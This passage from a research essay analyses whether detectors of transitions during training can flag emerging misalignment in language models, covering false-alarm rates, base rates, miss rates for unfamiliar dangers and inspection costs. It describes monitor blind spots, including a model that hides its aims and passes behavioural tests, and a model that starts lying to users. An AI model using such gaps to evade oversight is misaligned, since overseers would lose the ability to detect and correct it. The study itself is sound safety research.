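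Fang and colleagues prove a result of this sort for rules of limited flexibility, including neural networks of a fixed size. They show that, for sufficiently large networks, detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible cases is finite.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) removed the restriction on the rules in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* and found that the absence of overlap still isn't enough. If unfamiliar cases make up a share $\pi$ of the mixture, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below $\pi(1-\pi)$ in every domain without overlap. When 10% of cases are unfamiliar, this limit is 9%. Calling everything familiar gives an error of 10%, so the best possible guarantee is hardly better than having no detector.

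Garov and Chaudhuri also found more hopeful results by distinguishing two kinds of learnability. In uniform learnability, the designers can work out in advance how many examples will be enough for any domain in the set. In non-uniform learnability, the algorithm will eventually have enough examples, but the number depends on the domain, and the designers can't set a limit on it in advance.

| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable |
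|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| Familiar and unfamiliar cases are more than a known distance apart | Yes | If the familiar region has a known maximum width |
| No overlap, and the density of either kind changes smoothly, with a known limit | Yes | If the familiar region has a known maximum width |
| No overlap, and the familiar region is convex (has no holes or dents) | No, with two or more features | No, with two or more features |
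| No overlap, and the familiar region is convex with no probability concentrated on its boundary | Yes | No, with two or more features |

The second row is the easiest to apply to transitions. If every unfamiliar transition lies more than a distance $\tau$ from every benign one, a detector can accept anything within $\tau$ of a known benign transition and raise an alarm for the rest. It will never miss an unfamiliar transition, and its false alarms will decline as the known benign transitions cover more of the benign region.

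Filling that region could take a very large number of examples. Suppose each of four features ranges over a width of $5\tau$. Dividing each range into ten equal parts gives 10,000 cells, each just small enough for one known transition inside it to cover it completely. Five known transitions lie in at most five of them. Benign transitions may cluster in a small part of the space, which would make the task much easier, but five examples are too few to establish that.

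The impossibility results apply to transitions in one respect, since a designer who knows only benign transitions faces the same lack of information. But the results concern algorithms that must work in every domain of a large set, and real training might produce only the easier domains, so they don't show that every detector will fail in practice. Fang and colleagues conclude that no detection algorithm will work universally and that different situations need different algorithms.

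The positive results are harder to transfer. They assume independent samples from a fixed distribution, but successive training stages don't provide these, and most also require a known distance or limit on smoothness. No one knows how far the onset of misaligned behaviour is from benign transitions, and that distance depends on the features. The two may be close when measured by amount of drift alone, since safe stories also caused a good deal of drift in the fine-tuning tests.

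### How the choice of features changes what looks unfamiliar

Many novelty detectors estimate a probability density from known cases and treat low-density cases as anomalies. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) show in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that this method can fail even when the estimated density is exactly right, because density depends on how the designers express the measurements.

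Suppose a feature $x$ has density $p_X(x)$, and a designer replaces it with $z = f(x)$, where $f$ always increases. The new density is

$$p_Z(z) = \frac{p_X(x)}{f'(x)}.$$

Where $f$ is steep, it spreads the points out and lowers their density. Where it is shallow, it pushes them together and raises it.

For example, let $x$ measure the size of a transition on a scale from 0 to 1, with density $2x$, so that small transitions are rare. If the designer records the square of the size instead, the slope is $2x$ and the density is 1 everywhere. If the designer records the cube, the slope is $3x^2$ and the density is $2/(3x)$, which is highest for the smallest transitions:

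| Size of transition | Density of $x$ | Density of $x^2$ | Density of $x^3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 6.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.74 |

The original measurement, its square and its cube all contain the same information. The small transition looks anomalous with the original measurement, and the large one looks anomalous with the cube. No transition looks more anomalous than any other with the square.

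Le Lan and Dinh prove that designers can produce almost any ranking in this way. For any continuous score that stays above some positive number, some reversible change of features makes each point's density equal to its score. With two or more features, a designer can even swap the densities of a normal case and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Converting the features to a standard distribution therefore doesn't settle which cases are anomalous.

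Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that few designers would choose such contrived features on purpose. But most measurements have already passed through transformations that nobody chose with anomalies in mind. A designer can record a transition's duration in steps or in the logarithm of steps, and its effect as a change in loss or in probability, with no obviously correct choice in either case.

A detector can avoid the problem by using the ratio of the density of familiar cases to the density of unfamiliar ones, because the slope $f'(x)$ appears in both and cancels. But the designers must then specify how they expect unfamiliar cases to be distributed, which novelty detection was supposed to make unnecessary.

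Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a related argument in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. In one of their examples, familiar cases follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0, and unfamiliar ones have a mean of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect density model scores each case by its distance from 0 and has an AUROC of 0.86. A rule that treats higher values as less familiar describes the familiar cases badly, but its AUROC is 0.92 because the unfamiliar cases happen to have higher values. If their mean were −2 instead, the same rule's AUROC would be 0.08.

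Li and colleagues found similar problems in image classifiers. They trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used the Mahalanobis distance between its internal features to detect dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely above guessing. The network had not been trained to distinguish cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped heavily. Features chosen to distinguish known benign transitions from each other could be equally poor at separating them from a dangerous one.

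Other features can differ between familiar and unfamiliar cases, but irrelevant features can hide the difference. When Li and colleagues kept only the most useful combinations of features, AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed examples of the unfamiliar images to find these combinations, and the best combinations for one dataset made detection worse on others.

Adding some examples of danger to the calibration set may not help much either. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed to reject hamsters and mice. A detector calibrated on a few model organisms of misalignment might likewise recognise only similar ones.

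### Comparing checkpoints without labels

Designers can also let a method find the features by comparing two checkpoints directly. A crosscoder is a small network that learns one shared list of features from the activations of both. It reconstructs the activations of checkpoint $c$ on a text $x$ by adding up the few features that are active in that text:

$$h_c(x) \approx \sum_j a_j(x)\, v_{c,j}$$

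Both checkpoints share the activity $a_j(x)$ of feature $j$, but each has its own vector $v_{c,j}$ for that feature. If the vector is close to zero in the earlier checkpoint and long in the later one, the feature probably formed in between. Researchers don't have to name the feature in advance, because they can interpret it afterwards by reading the texts in which it is most active.

This is closer to what an overseer needs than a list of sizes and durations, because it gives the overseer something to interpret. POLCA's clusters, described earlier, have the same advantage.

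The method still depends on the choice of text and the scale of the activations. A crosscoder learns features that reduce its average reconstruction error on a sample of text, so it has the same trouble as the mean loss with inputs that are rare in the sample or missing from it. If the error is squared, doubling all the activations in one layer makes errors there count four times as much, which changes the features the crosscoder learns.

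A long list of new features doesn't solve the small-sample problem either. Comparing two checkpoints might produce thousands of them, but they all come from one stretch of one training run. By Thai and Nguyen's reasoning, they provide little evidence of how much the features of another benign transition would vary.

### Unfamiliar changes and dangerous ones

Even if a detector could recognise every unfamiliar transition, many of those transitions would be benign. The formation of induction heads would have counted as unfamiliar before researchers described them, and so would the multigram circuit that Wang and colleagues found with refined LLCs.

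A dangerous transition can also look more ordinary than a benign one. In Elliott and colleagues' experiment, the mouse's average LLC rose about twice as much when it learned to pursue the cheese as when it learned the misaligned aim of going to the corner. A detector tuned to changes of the smaller size would have rated the correction as more unusual than the transition that produced the misaligned aim.

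Misaligned behaviour might require almost no new mechanisms. A model that can already write a convincing liar in a story has most of what it needs to lie to a user, and it could start lying by using this ability in a new context. A crosscoder would find the feature for this ability in both checkpoints, so comparing the lengths of the feature's two vectors could miss the change.

Supporters of novelty detection can reply that the alarm only has to select cases for inspection. Banks already use anomaly detectors to choose which transactions a person should review for fraud. Similarly, an overseer could rank the transitions in a run by strangeness and examine the top five, which requires no p-value and therefore no minimum number of known transitions.

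This handles the small-sample problem well and makes novelty detection much more practical. It works less well if the overseer also wants to limit wasted inspections. A common method is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. With 20 transitions to test and a limit of 10%, reporting just one transition requires a p-value of 0.005 or less, which takes at least 199 known transitions. Even then, only alarms for familiar transitions count as false, so the overseer could meet the limit even if every alarm was for a harmless new skill.

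Inspectors can dismiss harmless novelties only if they can tell them from dangerous ones. They will also miss any dangerous transition that ranked as ordinary, because they don't examine it. An overseer could inspect some low-ranked transitions at random to estimate how often the ranking fails. But if one of 100 low-ranked transitions is dangerous, inspecting ten at random has only a 10% chance of including it.

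## Benign transitions, false alarms and misses

If benign transitions are common, a detector that responds to anything unfamiliar will raise mostly false alarms. Nobody knows how many benign or dangerous transitions a large training run contains, but we can work out what different numbers would imply.

### How many benign transitions a run contains

No laboratory appears to have published a count of transitions for a frontier model. In small open models, researchers have found anything from four transitions to tens of thousands of separately developing features, depending mostly on what they measured.

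The low figure comes from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), a study of 50 training runs of Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. The researchers calculated statistics of the parameters at each checkpoint, such as their overall size and variance, and fitted a hidden Markov model to these statistics. The hidden Markov model assigns every checkpoint to one of a fixed number of states. In 48 of the 50 runs, training moved through the states in a linear sequence. The 160-million-parameter models changed state at about steps 2,000, 18,000, 61,000 and 100,000.

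There were four transitions because the researchers used five states for every model size. They chose five because it was close to the statistical optimum for all sizes and made the sizes comparable, so the count doesn't show how many changes occurred during training. Van der Wal and colleagues cite work that found induction heads and at least three other kinds of attention head forming in Pythia models between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Their own method shows a single transition in that period for the 160-million-parameter models.

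A finer signal gives a much higher count. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders with between 6,144 and 98,304 features on activations from one layer of Pythia-160M at 32 checkpoints. Some features existed from the start, but most of the others began to form around step 1,000. Some of these appeared abruptly and some gradually, so not every new feature is a transition.

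The researchers again chose the number of features. Larger crosscoders reconstructed the activations better, so the data showed no obvious size at which to stop. The timing is also coarse, because Ge and colleagues used checkpoints about 14,000 steps apart in the last two-thirds of training. A feature that is missing from one checkpoint and strong in the next could have formed in ten steps or in thousands.

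Behavioural signals show fewer transitions. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) found that features continued to develop after accuracy had levelled off, changing from detecting particular tokens to detecting more abstract groups. Accuracy alone would have shown no changes in that period. Kangaslahti and colleagues likewise used POLCA and found many breakthroughs where the average loss showed almost none.

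### Loss spikes and planned changes

Loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training loss that are usually followed by a recovery, give some idea of how many alarms a large run might raise. *COPUS* (2026) recounts that the developers of PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, saw about 20 spikes during its training. Only two of the 50 Pythia runs had spikes. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an open language model, found that the vast majority of the model's spikes occurred in the first 40% of training. A team that measured its false-alarm rate late in such a run would therefore underestimate the rate for the early part.

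Many loss spikes are unrelated to new mechanisms. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) traces them to Adam, a common training algorithm that scales each step using a running average of recent squared gradients. If this average falls too far, the steps become too large for the curvature of the loss, and the loss jumps. In a transformer with about 10 million parameters, a measure of curvature accounted for all seven spikes. *COPUS* describes a similar effect when developers increase the batch size, because the running average takes a few steps to adjust.

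A few tokens can also cause a loss spike. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) found that a small group of tokens with losses above 100 caused most of the jump in the fast spikes it studied, and that ignoring as little as 0.2% of tokens removed the major spikes. The number of spikes is therefore a better guide to how often a loss-based detector would raise a false alarm than to how many transitions occurred.

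Developers also cause abrupt changes on purpose. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes the training of six open models. For the largest, with 375 billion parameters, the team changed the data mix partway through pretraining and then averaged the final checkpoints. It then trained the model in four more stages with new data and longer texts, and the learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak in the first stage. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to train five specialised copies, merged them and fine-tuned the result.

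That makes 13 planned changes, for which the team released 68 checkpoints. Any of these changes could trigger a change detector. An overseer would know when to expect the alarms, but something else could have changed at the same time.

A smooth change in the training settings can affect a detector's signal. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how much the models' internal representations shifted between checkpoints. The shift peaked near the end of the warm-up, the early period when the learning rate rises, and then declined roughly in line with the learning rate. A detector with a fixed threshold would therefore be more likely to raise an alarm near the end of the warm-up than late in training.

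### Whether small transitions would swamp an overseer

*Announcing Timaeus*, a post introducing a research organisation for developmental interpretability, acknowledges that nobody yet knows how common transitions are. In the comments, a reader objected that methods for detecting and locating transitions would be "firing all the time", and so be of little use unless researchers could also understand the transitions detected.

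Daniel Murfet, the mathematician who established the research agenda, replied that it was too early to know how many transitions there are. If there are many, he expected them to vary in scale, with the large ones easier to find. The formation of induction heads is large because it changes how the whole network computes. Finding small transitions would require more sophisticated tools, much as physicists need higher energies to probe shorter distances. So he didn't expect small transitions to overwhelm researchers, "because they're just hard to see in the first place".

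This may be right about the workload, but whatever hides a small benign transition can also hide a small dangerous one. Suppose a run contains 10,000 transitions, of which ten are dangerous, and danger is unrelated to size. A detector that can see only the ten largest transitions will give the overseer just ten alarms to check, but there is about a 99% chance that it will miss all ten dangerous transitions. A detector that could see every transition would find all ten, along with 9,990 harmless ones.

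The argument would be stronger if dangerous transitions were usually large. A new aim might reorganise much of a model, and a coarse signal could then be enough to detect it. The limited evidence from fine-tuning suggests otherwise, since alignment accounted for only about 3% of the change in behaviour in Arnold and Lörch's experiments. Murfet acknowledged that every transition that matters for alignment might be so small that finding it takes a lot of compute or very sophisticated ideas.

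Small transitions have also become easier to see since he wrote, at least in small models. Crosscoders and POLCA can both reveal changes that don't show up in the average loss. They might be impractical in a frontier run, because the memory and computation needed to train a crosscoder grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints, as Ge and colleagues note.

An unwanted change can escape notice because of its size, but also because it coincides with a harmless change. Between about steps 100 and 1,000, the Pythia models in *PolyPythias* began to learn grammatical gender agreement and suddenly developed a strong preference for words that identify men. The researchers consider such measures of bias unreliable, so the size of this effect is uncertain. But an overseer who investigated an alarm in this period could have accepted the grammatical learning as the explanation and stopped investigating.

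### What an alarm is worth

The probability that an alarm is right depends on the base rate $p$, the miss rate $m$ and the false-alarm rate $f$. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{danger} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{p(1-m)}{p(1-m) + (1-p)f}.$$

The numerator is the share of all checkpoints that are dangerous and raise an alarm. The denominator is that share plus the share that are safe and raise an alarm.

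Nghiem and colleagues measured their trait monitor's error rates. In the main test, 217 of 468 checkpoints were dangerous, and 213 of the monitor's 218 alarms (97.7%) were correct.

If only one checkpoint in 1,000 is dangerous and the error rates stay the same, 100,000 checkpoints include 100 dangerous ones, and the monitor detects about 98 of them. It also raises an alarm for about 1,990 of the 99,900 safe ones, so only about 4.7% of its alarms (98 of 2,088) are correct.

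| Share of checkpoints that are dangerous | Alarms that are right | False alarms for each correct one |
|---|---|---|
| 46.4% (the test) | 97.7% | 0.02 |
| 1 in 10 | 85% | 0.2 |
| 1 in 100 | 33% | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.7% | 20 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.05% | 2,000 |

An alarm from this monitor multiplies the odds that a checkpoint is dangerous by about 49, whatever the base rate. If about 2% of checkpoints are dangerous, about half of the alarms will be correct.

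The estimate that 4.7% of alarms would be right is uncertain, because Nghiem and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.4% to 4.4% for the false-alarm rate. At a base rate of one in 1,000, about 20% of alarms would be right if the false-alarm rate were 0.4%, and about 2% if it were 4.4%.

Common measures of a detector's quality don't show this problem. Du Plessis and colleagues warn that the AUROC can mislead when one class is much rarer than the other. They recommend "informedness", the share of dangerous cases detected plus the share of safe cases correctly ignored, minus 1. The trait monitor's informedness is 0.96, out of a maximum of 1. Informedness doesn't depend on the base rate, so it is useful for comparing detectors but doesn't show an overseer how often an alarm is correct.

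### Neighbouring checkpoints are not independent

The calculation treats the 468 test checkpoints as independent, but they came from only 36 runs, 13 from each. Neighbouring checkpoints have almost the same parameters, so the monitor is likely to make the same mistake on both. None of the five false alarms came from the 12 runs that stayed safe. If each safe checkpoint had independently had a 2% chance of raising an alarm, the chance of no false alarms across the 156 checkpoints in those runs would have been only about 4%.

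Counting runs instead of checkpoints changes the result. The monitor raised an alarm at some point in all 24 dangerous runs and in none of the 12 safe ones. With only 12 safe runs, however, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 22% per run, at 95% confidence. If one run in 1,000 were dangerous, the share of alarms that were correct could then be anywhere from under 0.5% to 100%.

The base rate also depends on both how many runs go wrong and how long they stay dangerous. One dangerous checkpoint in 1,000 could mean that one run in 100 goes wrong and stays dangerous for its last tenth. The monitor checks such a run many times, so a miss at one checkpoint may only delay the alarm. Repeated checks help little if the misses have a common cause, as when the random forest missed every dangerous checkpoint in a new model.

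An overseer should group consecutive alarms and investigate them together. Twenty false alarms in a row would then require one investigation, but could require up to twenty if they were scattered over a run.

### When an alarm justifies an inspection

An alarm that is right 4.7% of the time may still be worth investigating. Let $q$ be the probability of danger after the alarm, $C_{\text{false}}$ the cost of inspecting a safe checkpoint and $C_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of ignoring a dangerous one. Inspecting has an expected cost of $(1-q)\,C_{\text{false}}$, and ignoring the alarm has an expected cost of $q\,C_{\text{miss}}$. Inspection is better when

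$$q\,C_{\text{miss}} > (1-q)\,C_{\text{false}},$$

which rearranges to

$$q > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off for inspecting is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. A probability of 4.7% is far above this, so the overseer should inspect. Inspection would be worthwhile as long as a miss was more than about 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

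The monitor's usefulness still depends on the base rate. If one checkpoint in 100,000 is dangerous, a checkpoint that triggers an alarm has only a 0.05% chance of being dangerous, which is below the cut-off. Responding to every alarm would then lead to about twice the expected loss of having no monitor.

The right cut-off also depends on the response. Suppose a miss is 1,000 times as bad as running a round of behavioural tests, but only ten times as bad as stopping the run and returning to an earlier checkpoint. The cut-off for stopping is then 1/11, or about 9%, so an alarm with a 4.7% chance of being real justifies the tests but not stopping the run.

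This rule assumes that inspection always recognises danger. If inspectors recognise it only a fraction $s$ of the time, the cut-off becomes

$$\frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + s\,C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

At the original cost ratio of 1,000, if inspectors recognise one danger in ten, the cut-off is about 1%, so an alarm with a 4.7% chance of danger is still worth inspecting. If they recognise only one in 100, the cut-off rises to 9% and the same alarm is no longer worth inspecting. The inspectors' skill therefore matters as much as the detector's accuracy, particularly for a model that hides its aims.

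Nobody has measured these costs for a misaligned model, and the ratio of 1,000 is only an illustration. Du Plessis and colleagues point out that the costs of acting on a climate warning differ between populations and sectors, so different decision-makers may need different thresholds. A developer and the public could similarly disagree about the threshold for a training alarm, because the developer pays for the interruption but doesn't bear all the harm from a miss.

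Costs also affect how designers should set the detector's own threshold. One method that Du Plessis and colleagues describe chooses the threshold that brings the miss rate and the false-alarm rate closest to zero together. This treats both rates alike, but the expected cost per checkpoint is

$$p\,m\,C_{\text{miss}} + (1-p)\,f\,C_{\text{false}}.$$

The miss rate and the false-alarm rate have equal weight only when $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$ equals $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$. That is almost exactly true when the base rate is one in 1,000 and a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. If danger is ten times rarer, a percentage point of false alarms matters ten times as much as a percentage point of misses, and the threshold should be higher.

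### The miss rate for an unfamiliar danger

All these calculations use a miss rate of 1.8%, which the monitor achieved on emergent misalignment. Benign calibration data can't be used to estimate the miss rate for an unfamiliar danger. For example, suppose benign scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and designers set the threshold at 2.05 to get a false-alarm rate of 2%. The detector misses about 3% of dangerous transitions if their scores have the same spread and a mean of 4, but 98% if the mean is 0. The benign scores are identical in both cases, so collecting more of them can't show which case applies.

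The overall miss rate depends on the mixture of dangers. If a share $w$ is of an unfamiliar kind, it is

$$m = (1-w)\,m_{\text{known}} + w\,m_{\text{new}}.$$

If $m_{\text{known}}$ is 1.8%, half of all dangers are unfamiliar, and the detector misses every unfamiliar one, the overall miss rate is 51%. The team would still measure 1.8% in its tests.

The false-alarm rate puts an upper limit on the share of alarms that can be correct. If one checkpoint in 1,000 is dangerous and the false-alarm rate is 2%, at most 4.8% of alarms can be correct, even if the detector never misses. The false-alarm rate sets no useful lower limit. If the detector flags an unfamiliar danger only as often as it flags a safe checkpoint, the probability of danger stays at 0.1% whether or not the detector raises an alarm.

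To learn more about misses, researchers have to create several kinds of dangerous transition and test the detector on a kind they left out of calibration. The sample size is then the number of kinds, not the number of checkpoints. If a detector recognised all five of five new kinds, its miss rate for further kinds could still be as high as 45% at 95% confidence. That bound assumes the five are a random sample of the dangerous transitions that could arise, but in practice researchers test the kinds they know how to produce.

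### Cheap tests before costly ones

Nghiem and colleagues recommend their monitor as a lightweight first test that triggers a more resource-intensive behavioural evaluation. Suppose the second test detects 95% of dangerous checkpoints, raises false alarms on 1% of safe ones, and makes its errors independently of the first. Of the 100,000 checkpoints in the earlier example, only 2,088 (about 2%) go on to the second test. It confirms about 93 of the 98 dangerous ones and wrongly flags about 20 of the 1,990 safe ones. The share of alarms that are correct rises from 4.7% to 82%.

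The saving leads to a few extra misses, because a checkpoint that passes the first test never reaches the second. Testing every checkpoint would have found 95 dangerous ones instead of 93. When the monitor raises no alarm, the probability that a checkpoint is dangerous is about 0.002%. By the cost rule, a team should test even these checkpoints if a miss costs more than about 53,000 times as much as a test. Du Plessis and colleagues make the same point about the extreme case. If an action costs nothing, no warning is needed before taking it.

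It is a strong assumption that the two stages make independent errors. The trait monitor learned to predict the results of a behavioural test, so a similar test will probably miss some of the same problems. A model that answers every test question well while pursuing a hidden aim could pass both stages. A second test based on different evidence, such as an examination of the model's mechanisms, would be less likely to repeat the monitor's mistakes.

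### Combining detectors

Overseers can also run several detectors at once. If $k$ independent detectors each have a false-alarm rate $f$, the chance that at least one raises a false alarm is

$$1 - (1-f)^k.$$

If ten detectors each have a false alarm rate of 2%, and their false alarms are independent, the chance that at least one raises a false alarm is about 18%. To keep that chance at 2%, each detector would need a rate of about 0.2%, and the stricter thresholds would make it miss more transitions.

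The alternative is to require the detectors to agree. The following table assumes two independent detectors, each with a miss rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. As before, the base rate is one in 1,000 and a miss counts 1,000 times as much as a false alarm. The last column gives the expected loss per checkpoint, with one false alarm counted as 1.

| Rule | Misses | False alarms | Alarms that are right | Expected cost |
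|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 20% | 2% | 3.8% | 0.22 |
| Alarm if either sounds | 4% | 3.96% | 2.4% | 0.08 |
| Alarm only if both sound | 36% | 0.04% | 62% | 0.36 |

Raising an alarm only when both detectors fire makes alarms much more trustworthy, but this rule has the highest expected loss because it misses over a third of the dangerous transitions. Raising an alarm when either detector fires has the lowest expected loss, even though only 2.4% of its alarms are correct. Choosing a rule by how often its alarms are correct would therefore select the worst of the three.

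Agreement is more useful for confirming that a change was real. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* tracked several statistics of a small model's generated text, including the length of its correct words and the variety of its incorrect ones. In all five runs, the statistics changed sharply together between about steps 230 and 250. The researchers argue that no single statistic would have been as convincing. But the statistics are not independent, because they all describe the same text, and none would have detected a change that didn't affect it.

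The 4% miss rate for the "either" rule is optimistic because real detectors usually share some weaknesses. If both detectors miss the same 20% of dangers, adding the second doesn't reduce misses and may still add false alarms. Combining detectors that use different signals therefore makes sense, even if the second is weaker on its own than another detector of the first type.

### Recalibrating for a new run

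Recalibration can reduce false alarms from benign transitions that recur across runs. In *PolyPythias*, most transitions happened at similar steps in runs of the same model size. For the models with 160 million parameters, the last transition came at about step 100,000, with a standard deviation of 1,600 steps. An overseer could train several small models first, note when their benign transitions happen, and raise the detector's threshold around the same points in the main run.

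The results give some support for using small models as a guide to larger ones. The researchers fitted their hidden Markov model to small models and used it to assign states to the checkpoints of the 410-million-parameter runs. The number of checkpoints in each state explained at least 96% of the variation in those runs' final performance, but only 18% when the hidden Markov model was fitted to the smallest models. Most of this variation came from the two runs with loss spikes, so the test mainly shows that the method could recognise those two.

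The timing was less reliable in the larger models. Even without the two unstable runs, the first transition in the 410-million-parameter models came at step 18,000 on average, with a standard deviation of more than 22,000. The method also worked too late to serve as an alarm. Although the two unstable runs departed from the usual sequence of states long before their performance fell, the researchers needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final performance reliably.

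Raising the threshold whenever a benign transition is due would also make the detector more likely to miss a dangerous one that occurs at the same time. The simultaneous changes in grammar and gender bias show that this is a practical concern. It would be safer to keep the threshold unchanged and use the expected date only to decide which alarms to investigate first.

Recalibrating a detector such as the trait monitor means collecting labelled dangerous examples from the new model. Doing so recovered most of the monitor's performance on Qwen 2.5 14B, as described earlier. Nghiem and colleagues treat recalibration as a one-time step whose results later runs can reuse, provided the model, training method and starting point stay similar. Recalibration lowers the miss rate only for the kinds of danger in the new examples.

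### What triggers a review in practice

Laboratories already run automatic alarms during training, and the best-documented ones respond to loss spikes. *K2-V2* flags a reading when it is more than 5 standard deviations above its usual level. If ordinary fluctuations followed a normal distribution, only about one reading in 3.5 million would be that high. The developers ignore narrow spikes and return to an earlier checkpoint only after wide ones, which sometimes damage the model's performance on later tasks.

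*Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes a system used to train the Ling models. When the system detects a spike, it skips that update and puts the data back into a later batch. If the spike persists, it lowers the learning rate.

These procedures are a working example of screening that takes little effort, followed by a response that takes much more. They also depend on experience that people monitoring for misalignment don't have. Developers have seen enough spikes to know that narrow ones rarely matter, and they can check this by measuring performance afterwards. A dangerous change that coincided with a narrow spike would look harmless.

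Other reviews begin with the model's behaviour. In *K2-Horizon*, the K2 Team describes evaluating its models throughout development to catch regressions and guide later training. Its smaller models became prone to repeating themselves in loops after extensive training on long tasks, so the team added a short stage of training on examples of the looping. In its smallest model, one round of reinforcement learning caused entropy collapse, in which a model's outputs lose their variety, and the team changed the order of training. Both problems were visible in what the models wrote. The team describes checking safety at the end of development, after it has optimised the model for use.

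OpenAI also monitors its reinforcement-learning runs. But no laboratory appears to have published a rule that triggers a review when a model's internal mechanisms change, or the error rates of such an alarm in a frontier run. Without those rates and an estimate of the base rate, outsiders can't calculate how likely an alarm is to be correct.
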